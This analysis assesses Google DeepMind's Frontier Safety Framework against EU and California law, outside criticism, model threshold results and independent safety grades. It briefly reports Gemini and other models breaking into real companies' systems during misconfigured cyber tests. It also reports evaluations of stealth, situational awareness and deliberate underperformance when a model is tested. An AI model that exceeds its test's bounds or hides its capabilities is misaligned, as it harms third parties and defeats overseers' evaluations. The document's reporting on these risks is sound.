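The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate such models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Google signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance that was published in July 2025. Kent Walker, who contributed to version 2.0 of the framework, announced the decision to sign on 30 July 2025 but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

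The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework and give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, whether input from outsiders affects that decision, and how it allocates responsibility for risk. Signatories must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, at least once every 12 months. They normally have to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the European market.

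Much of this reappears in Google's text. Version 3.0, published seven weeks after the EU duties began, introduced the yearly check on adequacy and adherence and used the Act's term "systemic risk" for its subject. Google DeepMind also changed its wording on outside involvement from "where appropriate" to "where required or appropriate". The code asks companies to define responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, and in version 3.1 Google states that it has done so. The governance section therefore reads more like a statement of compliance than an explanation for the public.

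The Commission enforces the Act through the AI Office. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's main powers over these developers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the bodies outside Google, it most clearly has the power to stop a release, though only in the European market. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act.

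### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Google meets the revenue test and, given how capable the Gemini models are, almost certainly meets the computing test.

The law requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights and its internal governance. The company must review the framework every year and update it as appropriate. Google adopted similar wording in version 3.1 of its own framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

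Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their duties under SB 53 and the EU rules. Google does not appear to have done so, which the critique tentatively welcomes. With a single document, regulators will probably read the same promises that Google makes to the public. But a single document also gives Google a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break. Google DeepMind removed the councils' names in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. It has given no reason, and a planned reorganisation could explain the change as well as the new legal duties could.

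The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a trivial sum for Google, but a finding that it had broken its own safety rules would be embarrassing. The framework's vague wording would make some violations hard to prove. Releasing a model at the cyber CCL with no internal approval would be a fairly clear breach, but if a junior committee had approved the release, Google could argue that this committee was the appropriate governance function.

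SB 53 has firmer requirements for informing the government than the Framework does, because they don't depend on whether Google thinks sharing would be helpful. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

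The law also prohibits companies from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

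## Has Google kept to it, according to outsiders?

Nobody outside Google appears to have published a full check of whether the company follows the Framework. Outsiders have judged how good the rules are, which anyone can do by reading them. They have also complained about what Google publishes and when, which they can check against the dates on its documents. They have a much harder time finding out whether staff follow the rules, because testing, response planning and approvals all happen inside the company. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from Google.

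Google DeepMind aimed to implement version 1.0 in full by early 2025. When it announced version 2.0 that February, it said it had applied the Framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. That suggests it was roughly on schedule, although it didn't say that every part was in place. Version 1.0 also contained few firm rules that the company could have broken.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known complaint concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most capable AI, anyone could use the model for free from 25 March 2025. Google published nothing about safety testing with it. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document reporting a model's tests, limits and safeguards, because Google considered the release "experimental".

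Critics said this broke several promises. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) in April that Google had agreed to produce such reports in commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code of conduct in 2024. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One of these was to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations, with some exceptions. Google's spokesperson did not tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

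Google published a model card later in April, which Bankston, an AI governance expert, called "meager" and "worrisome", Fortune reported. The company said it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that it might then publish no separate results for versions trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google postponed the full technical report until after the general release of the 2.5 series. The public had been using the model for more than six weeks by 9 May. The report was out by 1 August, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it.

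In July a member of the UK Parliament asked the government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Clark added that the UK AI Security Institute was discussing with developers how they put their safety frameworks into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

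In an open letter to Demis Hassabis on 29 August, sixty parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK (2025) organised the letter, and TIME reported that the former defence secretary Des Browne signed it. The signatories also complained, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the first model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations".

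Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But the company reportedly told TIME that the institute didn't have access to the model before its release. Testing after release can still find problems, but it can't have influenced the decision to release the model in March.

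The critics had the better case on publication. Google released a very capable model and explained its testing later, and calling the model "experimental" does little to excuse that when anyone could use it. Google could still argue that it kept the Seoul promise, because the wording sets no deadline.

The complaint was about those other promises, not the Framework. Version 2.0, which applied at the time, set no date for publishing test results. It required an approved safety case before general availability only for a model that had reached a CCL, and Google says Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The "experimental" label could have mattered more with a more dangerous model, since Google might have argued that an experimental release didn't count as general availability. Version 3.0 rules out that argument because it covers every external deployment.

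*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a reporting standard called STREAM to assess how the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 describe chemical and biological tests. All three reports were comparatively detailed for their time, so Google's main failing with Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably that it published late, not that it was unusually secretive. The comparison covers only what the companies disclosed, so it can't show whether they ran the tests well or acted on the results.

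### Which thresholds have the models reached?

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results for that model and looks back at two earlier ones.

| Model | Help with CBRN weapons | Help with cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; Google at first could not rule out the CCL, then did | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
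| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold not reached, under revised criteria | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

Google's response to these results broadly fits the procedure. It analysed the models further once they crossed an alert threshold, concluded that none had reached a CCL, and kept mitigations in place anyway. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, its policy is to say so and mitigate accordingly. But version 2.0 also required a governance body to approve a response plan after an alert. Google's summary of the results for the 2.5 models doesn't mention a plan or an approver, so outsiders can't tell whether that step took place.

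Deep Think crossed Google's CBRN alert threshold, and a few months later Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had changed the threshold in between. Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google looked more directly at how much extra harm a model might cause in the real world, and it called the new threshold "more appropriately calibrated" to that. The result doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro knew less than Deep Think. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the cloning part, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

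One reasonable argument for the new approach is that a model can improve at exam questions without becoming much more useful to poorly resourced groups seeking dangerous help. Experts who tried to get such help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time compared with searching the web, and that its answers lacked the detail these groups would need. Still, Google changed the rule and then used the new version to clear its next major model, and it has not published a score that would have triggered the alert. Readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold.

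The cyber results are easier to follow. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original benchmark, which was enough to cross the alert threshold and left little room for the benchmark to measure further progress. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Google doesn't say how many of the newer challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL, so these results give only a rough idea of how far the model is from it.

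Google reported no alerts in the other domains. Gemini 3 Pro beat the 2.5 models on tasks that resemble AI research, but its overall score was substantially below the alert threshold. It was not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. In exploratory tests related to misalignment, it solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

### What do outside testers add?

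Google says that specialist groups tested Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods and that their findings informed its decisions on the CCLs. The chemical and biological testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it was of minimal use to those with less training and sometimes made things worse. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades, and found its answers too incomplete to help much.

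These findings agree with Google's own, which is mildly reassuring. But Google chose the testers, summarised their work and did not name them. A critic in Zvi's newsletter on AI asked why Google had not named them, since named testers could at least confirm that it had described their findings correctly. This criticism seems right, because Google could name the testers even if they wanted their methods kept private. The testers also worked with an earlier version of the model, though Google says, based on its own tests, that the final version was not materially more capable.

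The most informative outside evidence on biology may be a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. It randomly assigned novices to work with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone, and measured how well they did practical tasks in a biological threat scenario. This is much closer to the real danger than a written exam, because many people who can follow a protocol on paper can't carry it out in the lab. Google considered preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but the trial did not test that model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, provided part of the funding.

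Outside testing has also gone wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies in May 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by a vendor called Irregular. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also broke into real systems, and Irregular said all the breaches were part of the same issue. OpenAI said its models had been told they were in a simulation, and blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access.

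Constantin argues that this is more about managing suppliers than about models escaping control. That is mostly fair, although the vendor's mistake could do real damage only because the models were capable of breaking in. Irregular told the developers in late July, and Google was the last of the four to confirm its part publicly, in September. The delay doesn't seem to have violated the Framework, because Google promises little in it about telling outsiders.

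### Gemini 4 and the move to staged releases

Google handled Gemini 4 Argon differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It first gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, published on 1 October 2026. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access. Paying users got the model around mid-October, and Dragan and Popa published their account of its safety on 13 October. The explanation therefore came at about the same time as the wider release, as critics had wanted in 2025.

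Press reports say that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for both CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. If so, the question under the Framework is now whether the safeguards are good enough, rather than whether the model is too weak to be dangerous, as it was with Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders need evidence that the safeguards work, which a score on a biology exam doesn't provide.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses how much dangerous cyber, chemical and biological use the safeguards catch and how well they withstand people trying to get round them. It has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation. The CBRN assessment also considers whether the model might notice that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. This matters for the Framework because an early warning evaluation won't work if the model hides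 what it can do.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. This finding supports keeping Argon below the lower ML R&D threshold, which depends on acceleration that has already happened. It is also the hardest finding for outsiders to check, because only Google knows how fast its research is going, and Google benefits from reporting little acceleration.

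Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports Google's figures for the model without safeguards, which scored 88.2% on a test of finding real software flaws and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. Google also said that serious misalignment alerts in its internal coding environments had fallen by almost 80% compared with Argon. It's hard to know how good this news is without the number of alerts.

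Less than two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google DeepMind tells readers on its safety page that they can see the "full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports. Google does not appear to have published a separate Framework report for Carbon, although it may have reported results elsewhere. Version 3.1 allows Google to skip a full new assessment if it doesn't believe that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But Carbon's main selling point is cybersecurity, and the model before it may already have been at the cyber CCL, so Google should at least publish its reasoning.

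### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent outside grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, which Google DeepMind completed. Google DeepMind came third with a C, or 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

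| Domain | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | B+ |
| Overall | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |

Google DeepMind's grade from the Future of Life Institute has risen slightly. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, ranked it third of seven companies, with a C- and a score of 1.76. Hardin (2025) announced that result for the institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In the winter edition, Google DeepMind got a C and a score of 2.01. Cumming (2025) wrote that the institute concluded in that edition that safety practices across the industry fell short of companies' public commitments. The rise is less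 than one step on the grading scale, and the institute added companies and indicators between editions, so it would be a mistake to read much into it.

In explaining its grade, the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with extending the Framework to manipulation, misalignment and use inside the company. It asked for measurable thresholds, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also said it was unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. The critic of version 3.1 at the Centre for the Governance of AI had made a similar point about stopping a release.

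The institute also wants Google DeepMind to restore its earlier promise on pausing development. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened similar promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Google's wording did get weaker, though the original promise was already weak. The criticism concerns how Google changed its rules, and doesn't show that Google broke the rules it had.

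The grade for safety frameworks mostly measures how good the rules are. The risk assessment grade comes closer to measuring conduct, because the institute tells its reviewers to focus on assessments that companies have carried out rather than on what they say they will do. Google DeepMind scores slightly better on risk assessment than on its Framework. But the reviewers still rely on what companies publish and the answers they give, and can't inspect a response plan or sit in on a release decision. Some indicators are unrelated to the Framework, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

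The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Argon report, the breaches in Irregular's tests or the move of Google's AI responsibility team out of DeepMind.

Two of the seven reviewers have links to organisations that Google DeepMind thanked for their input on version 2.0 of the Framework. Robert Trager is international governance lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute. This doesn't show that either of them worked on the Framework, and the low marks give little sign of favouritism, but the reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check. The UK institute is in a more awkward position because it advised on the Framework and then tested Gemini 2.5. The other testers are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many of them have also done both.
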